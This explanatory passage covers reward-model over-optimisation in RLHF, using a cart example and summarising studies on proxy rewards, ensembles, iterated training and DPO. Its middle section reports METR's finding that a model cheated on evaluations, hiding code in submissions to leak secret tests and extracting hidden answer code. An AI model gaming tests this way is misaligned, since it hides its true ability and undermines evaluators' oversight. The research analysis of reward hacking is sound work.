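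For the cart, the promise holds by definition because the designer wrote the cost, so run A at 160 is better than run B at 200. The promise isn't guaranteed to hold for a fitted score. Suppose the cart gets a single push of size p towards 0. The true cost is 100 + p² + (10 − p)², which is lowest at p = 5. An analyst who doesn't know this formula has the correct costs for pushes of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and fits a straight line to them. The best-fitting line is 196 − 12p.

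| Push | Fitted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 196 | 200 |
| 4 | 148 | 152 |
| 5 | 136 | 150 |
| 10 | 76 | 200 |
| 15 | 16 | 350 |

Up to a push of 5, following the fitted line lowers the true cost. Beyond that, the fitted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises, which researchers call **over-optimisation**. An engineer would notice that a fitted cost of 16 is too low, because the starting position alone costs 100. A reward model's scores have no such floor or ceiling to check against.

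### Where the true score turns down

Measuring over-optimisation in a chatbot takes a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. They treated this model's scores as the "gold standard", correct by definition, and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

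They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was **best-of-n**, which leaves the chatbot unchanged, samples n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-n moves the policy by a KL divergence of ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b ln d)

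The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-n has lost its entire gain at four times the KL divergence of the peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, chosen here only for illustration, best-of-n gives these scores:

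| Answers sampled | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. This test makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted to existing data.

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge", so it isn't a perfect stand-in for people either.

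Larger proxies and more comparisons both raised the gold score, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The KL penalty worked only like stopping early, since the gold score at any given divergence was the same with the penalty as without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be especially sensitive to their settings.

Ordinary noise in the proxy wouldn't explain the downturn. Suppose true scores and errors are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Answers that score 2 above average on the proxy then have true scores 1 above average, on average, and those that score 4 above have true scores 2 above. The proxy overstates the gain, but answers with higher proxy scores are still better on average. For the true score to fall, the errors must behave differently, for instance by growing as answers move away from the training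 data, as they did for the straight line. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, and optimisation keeps making answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

### How far the comparisons reach

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how data size affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model true scores as independent draws from a bell curve and prove that, on average, no method can gain more than

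gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the spread of the true scores, K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the current prompt. The limit involving M arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others.

With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, the logarithm is 6.4, so moving the policy beyond a KL divergence of 6.4 cannot raise the limit. Doubling the number of comparisons would extend the useful range by only 0.7.

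To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the best gold score rose in line with √(ln M), with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, at 0.990, and growth in proportion to M fitted much worse, at 0.571. The data don't clearly separate the first two curves for this proxy, but both imply steeply diminishing returns, since √(ln M) rises by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

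The researchers measured these gains at the best stopping point, which they found using the gold score. Someone training a real chatbot doesn't have that score. The researchers also used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy.

### Pessimism, ensembles and fresh labels

A reward model can be accurate on average and still fail under search. An average squared error of 0.01 could mean an error of 0.1 on every answer, or an error of 1 on one answer in a hundred and none on the rest. In the second case, ten samples have about a 10 per cent chance of including a badly scored answer, and 500 samples have about a 99 per cent chance. If the error raises that answer's score, best-of-n will tend to pick it.

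Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that best-of-n can get worse in this way once n is large enough. They also proved a limit on how well any method can do with an imperfect reward model. The limit depends on coverage, which measures how much more probable a better policy makes its answers than the reference policy does. If the reference policy produces run A of the cart once in a hundred times and the better policy always produces it, coverage is 100. In the worst case, any method falls short of the better policy by at least a quarter of √(coverage × average squared error). With an average squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is at least 0.25.

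Huang and colleagues' remedy is a form of pessimism, which means trusting a high score less where the reward model could easily be wrong. Their method penalizes an answer in proportion to the ratio of its new probability to its old one, rather than the logarithm of that ratio. If an answer becomes a hundred times as probable, the ratio is 100, while the KL penalty would use its logarithm, 4.6. They proved that with this penalty, drawing more samples does not eventually ruin the result. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose and then fell as n grew, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not fall.

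Another way to find doubtful scores is to train several reward models and see where they differ, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed. Suppose three models score a familiar answer 4, 4 and 3 and a strange one 9, 2 and 1. The strange answer has the higher average, 4 against 3.7, but the familiar one wins if each answer is judged by its lowest score, 3 against 1. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) optimises this kind of worst case. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends giving each answer a distribution of possible rewards and deriving a single cautious reward from it.

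All this depends on the models making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much averaging helps when they don't. If J judges have errors of variance σ² and the average correlation between any two is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

When the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones and a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more never raises the equivalent number above two.

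Disagreement among judges can't reveal mistakes they all share. For instance, everyone who judges the cart from silent films may overrate run B in the same way. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect such an error, since the same scores would arise if the shared error were real quality. Detecting it requires an outside check, and they suggest using two of different kinds, such as a program that verifies answers and a judge from outside the ensemble.

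Fresh labels from people are one such check, and Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that they needed them throughout training. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which engineers fit the reward model, train the policy, collect comparisons of the new policy's answers and start again. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that k rounds add an amount proportional to ln k to the gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested such loops with a gold reward model. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and improvements began to level off after three rounds. The most robust variant started each round from the original policy, although this left the policy less room to improve.

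New labels may not help if the reward model is too simple to learn from them. Suppose the analyst of the cart follows the fitted line to a push of 10, measures the true costs of pushes from 8 to 12, and fits a new line to those costs alone. The new line slopes upwards by 20 per unit, so the next recommendation is not to push at all. In further rounds, the recommendation swings back and forth. Fitting a curve with a squared term would give the best push, 5, at once.

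Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse a worse case, in which the policy produces answers that the reward model overrates and retraining on those answers reinforces the error. In their small-scale tests, this was particularly likely when the reward model could not represent the true scores. They propose penalising the policy for the effect its answers will have on the next reward model, and report that this prevented the collapse in a 1-billion-parameter language model. Their findings are consistent with the gains from fresh labels in the 2025 simulations, since new data helps a reward model much more when it can represent the true scores.

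### Written tests fail too

A defender of learned rewards can reply that people also write bad objectives. In June 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Programs score many such tasks, so scoring them doesn't require a reward model to predict what people would prefer.

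METR detected more cheating in the model than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended mostly on how METR treated these attempts.

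| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement and says the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to approve the post, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A training run that used the same tests as rewards would have rewarded the cheating, but this was an evaluation, so it doesn't show that training on such tests caused it.

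So a written objective doesn't guarantee that better optimisation gives a better result. The cart's cost is safe partly because the engineer computes it from a model, which the cart can't interfere with, whereas an agent that can edit files can reach the program that grades it. A bad test still differs from a bad reward model. METR could identify the rule that each attempt broke, and a programmer who finds a loophole can close it, but an overrated answer breaks no rule, so the only way to find out that it is overrated is to ask people again.

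### Why a finished answer is a single choice

In principle, a chatbot makes a long sequence of decisions. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. Bellman's recursion seems well suited to this problem.

Two features simplify the problem. The next state is certain because it is the old text plus one more token, and only the finished answer gets a score, so the total reward is that score. The KL penalty also applies to the answer as a whole, because the log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the answer. One can therefore treat the entire answer as one action, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does. Nothing follows that action, so there is no cost-to-go to compute, and the problem becomes a **contextual bandit**.

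A single choice can still be a hard one. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ answers that are 100 tokens long.

### Training without a reward model

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), takes this simplification further and drops both the reward model and reinforcement learning. It starts from the best policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward:

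r(y) = β ln(π*(y) / ρ(y)) + β ln Z

As before, ρ is the reference policy and β sets the size of the penalty. Z is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two scores, so Z cancels. For a chosen answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂,

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β ln(π*(y₁) / ρ(y₁)) − β ln(π*(y₂) / ρ(y₂))

Now put this gap into the loss that normally fits the reward model, with the policy in training, π, in place of π*:

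loss = ln(1 + exp(β ln(π(y₂) / ρ(y₂)) − β ln(π(y₁) / ρ(y₁))))

The policy is the only unknown left. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same steps. Nobody can compute the normalizing constant Z for text, but it isn't needed because comparisons depend only on the differences between scores, and Z cancels out of those.

Suppose runs A, B and C are the only possible answers for the cart, with equal reference probabilities and β = 1. The viewer chose A over B 731 times in 1,000, so the loss for that pair is lowest when A is 731/269, or 2.7, times as probable as B. The viewer chose B over C 924 times in 1,000, so B must be 924/76, or 12.2, times as probable as C. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.715, 0.263 and 0.022. A reward model and a KL penalty produced the same policy for this viewer, but DPO reaches it by fitting comparisons alone.

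The paper reports that DPO performed similarly to or better than existing methods, including those based on PPO, with almost no tuning. It leaves open whether over-optimisation would appear in a new form. Aouad and colleagues cite later work that found the same rise and fall in methods without a reward model. The formula shows one way DPO can go wrong. If A beats B in every comparison, the loss keeps falling as the probability of B approaches zero, however large β is, so the KL penalty in the derivation no longer restrains the policy.

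### Why new samples often win

In theory, then, reinforcement learning seems unnecessary for chatbots. Information theory also supports this view. The reward model learns from people's comparisons, so it can't contain more information about their preferences than those comparisons do. Having the chatbot write new answers for the reward model to score adds no human judgement either.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, made this argument precise by proving that the two routes lead to the same policy if the optimisation is exact and if policies and reward models can express the same set of scoring functions. They then asked why comparisons by universities and companies nevertheless usually favour training with new samples.

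In their own test, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The offline version used DPO on a fixed set of human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair for DPO. Both versions started from the same model and used the same loss and settings. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version won more often. A round of online training with no new human data also improved a model already trained with offline DPO. That advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of data.

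Swamy and colleagues then looked for the cause of this advantage. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the result, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples simply made the optimisation easier. The advantage also did not depend on a wide variety of training answers. They found a clue in the reward models. Those that gave one score to the whole answer predicted unseen comparisons better than those that built their score from token probabilities, as DPO does, although both started from the same model and learned from the same data.

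Their explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. First, a simple judge is fitted to the comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that some simple judge would score highest. Offline DPO searches among all policies, so it needs more data to find an equally good one.

The cart has a similar gap. With ten pushes, the best policy has ten different gains, all determined by the weight on effort. An analyst who knows the form of the cost can learn that weight from a few comparisons and compute the gains, while someone who fits the gains directly has to find ten numbers. With only one push, the best gain is 1/(1 + weight), so both approaches have to learn one number and the advantage disappears.

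Swamy and colleagues tested the same prediction on language models. When summaries were only two words long, online training improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. They also tried a reward that counted the words a summary shared, in order, with a particular human summary. Scoring a summary this way requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knows it can write it out. Online training brought no improvement with this reward.

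The two-word test is weaker, because such short summaries may leave little room to improve. The shared-words test doesn't have this problem, since a second pass of offline training still raised the score slightly. These results come from one kind of task and fairly small models, and the researchers claim only to have found less evidence against their explanation than against the others.

Their "reinforcement learning" was also modest, with no critic and no forecasts. The benefit came from writing new answers and scoring them. That is good evidence for the trial and error that Thorndike studied, but it isn't evidence that chatbots need Bellman's recursion.

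### Token by token

Rafailov and colleagues show in *From r to Q* (2024) that the recursion can still be recovered from the chatbot's own probabilities. They again treat each token as an action and prove that every reward function over tokens corresponds to exactly one set of optimal Q-values. The proof works backward from the end of the text, as Bellman did. A token's reward is its Q-value minus the value of the text it leads to.

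Suppose each of the cart's runs is an answer made of two tokens, one for each push. A fourth run, D, has pushes −6 and 0, costs 168, and scores −4.2 on the viewer's scale. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities for the four runs, the Q-value of a first push is the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over the runs it can lead to. For a first push of −6, the Q-value is ln(e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴·²) = −3.40.

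| First push | Possible runs | Q-value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | A, D | −3.40 | 0.820 |
| −10 | B | −5.00 | 0.166 |
| 0 | C | −7.50 | 0.014 |

After a first push of −6, the policy picks −2 with probability 0.55. Run A therefore has a probability of 0.820 × 0.55 = 0.45, the same as the formula for whole answers gives. The two readings describe the same policy. This recursion resembles Bellman's, but it takes the logarithm of a sum where his takes a maximum.

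A language model computes a number for each possible next token, then converts these numbers into probabilities. On this reading, the numbers are Q-values, so DPO teaches a model the reward-to-go of every token without a separate critic. Swamy and colleagues use this to support their explanation. Q-values are easy to turn into a policy, so learning them from comparisons must be about as hard as learning the policy itself. A reward is harder to turn into a policy because reinforcement learning has to solve the whole sequential problem.

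### When the steps matter again

Treating each token as a separate choice is equivalent to treating the whole answer as one choice only if the model writes all the text. An agent that talks to a customer or runs a program also receives replies it didn't choose, which act like wind on the cart. The formula for the best policy over whole runs would make runs with helpful gusts more probable, but the controller can't influence the wind. It has to choose each push by averaging over the possible gusts, as in Bellman's original equation.

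Long tasks also bring back the problem of assigning credit to individual steps. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes two ways to reward a model for finding a path through a network. One gives a reward only at the end, based on whether the whole path is valid. The other also penalises each step between points that aren't connected. If only the sixth of ten steps is invalid, the first method gives all ten the same low score, while the second penalises the sixth. *Q-SFT* (2024) adapts Q-learning to language models for tasks with several turns, such as dialogue, where an early question may prove useful only much later.

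METR's account includes such an intermediate step. A submission that reveals something about the hidden tests may earn no reward by itself, but it makes a high final score easier to get. A good critic would learn to assign a high value to that submission, just as it learns to assign one to an upright pole. Getting the final score right therefore matters more as sequential optimisation improves.

Swamy and colleagues expect the advantage of online training to grow on tasks that need longer planning, but they did not test this.

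### Which guarantees survive

Several theorems still apply, each under its own conditions.

| Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|
| There is an exact formula for the best policy under a KL penalty | The scores are fixed, and the policy controls the whole answer |
| Q-learning converges to the correct values | The learner keeps a separate entry for every state and action, keeps trying them all, and shrinks its steps suitably |
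| DPO and RLHF reach the same policy | Optimisation is exact, and policies and reward models can express the same scores |
| More samples don't ruin pessimistic selection | Someone has set the strength of the charge to suit the reward model's error |

The first three hold even if the scores are wrong, because they concern only the search for a high score. The fourth allows for errors, but its strength depends on their average size, and measuring that requires judgements that the reward model wasn't trained on.

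Nobody has yet repeated the gold-standard experiments with people at a comparable scale. A direct test would fit reward models to 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 human comparisons and train a chatbot against each one, saving copies at increasing KL divergences. New people would then compare the copies without knowing which was which. If Aouad and colleagues are right, the divergence at which people stop preferring the later copies should rise by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in data. If people never began to prefer earlier copies within the range of divergences that laboratories use, over-optimisation would be a smaller practical problem than the simulations suggest.

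To test whether sequential optimisation is still needed, one could train the same model in three ways on tasks of 1, 10 and 100 steps, with equal computing time and a grader that the model can't tamper with. The first version would learn offline from a fixed set of comparisons, the second from new attempts with a single final score, and the third from new attempts with a critic that forecasts that score at every step. If the critic helped more on longer tasks, that would show that Bellman's recursion is still worth the computation it takes. If the second and third versions did equally well at every length, sampling and grading would be enough.
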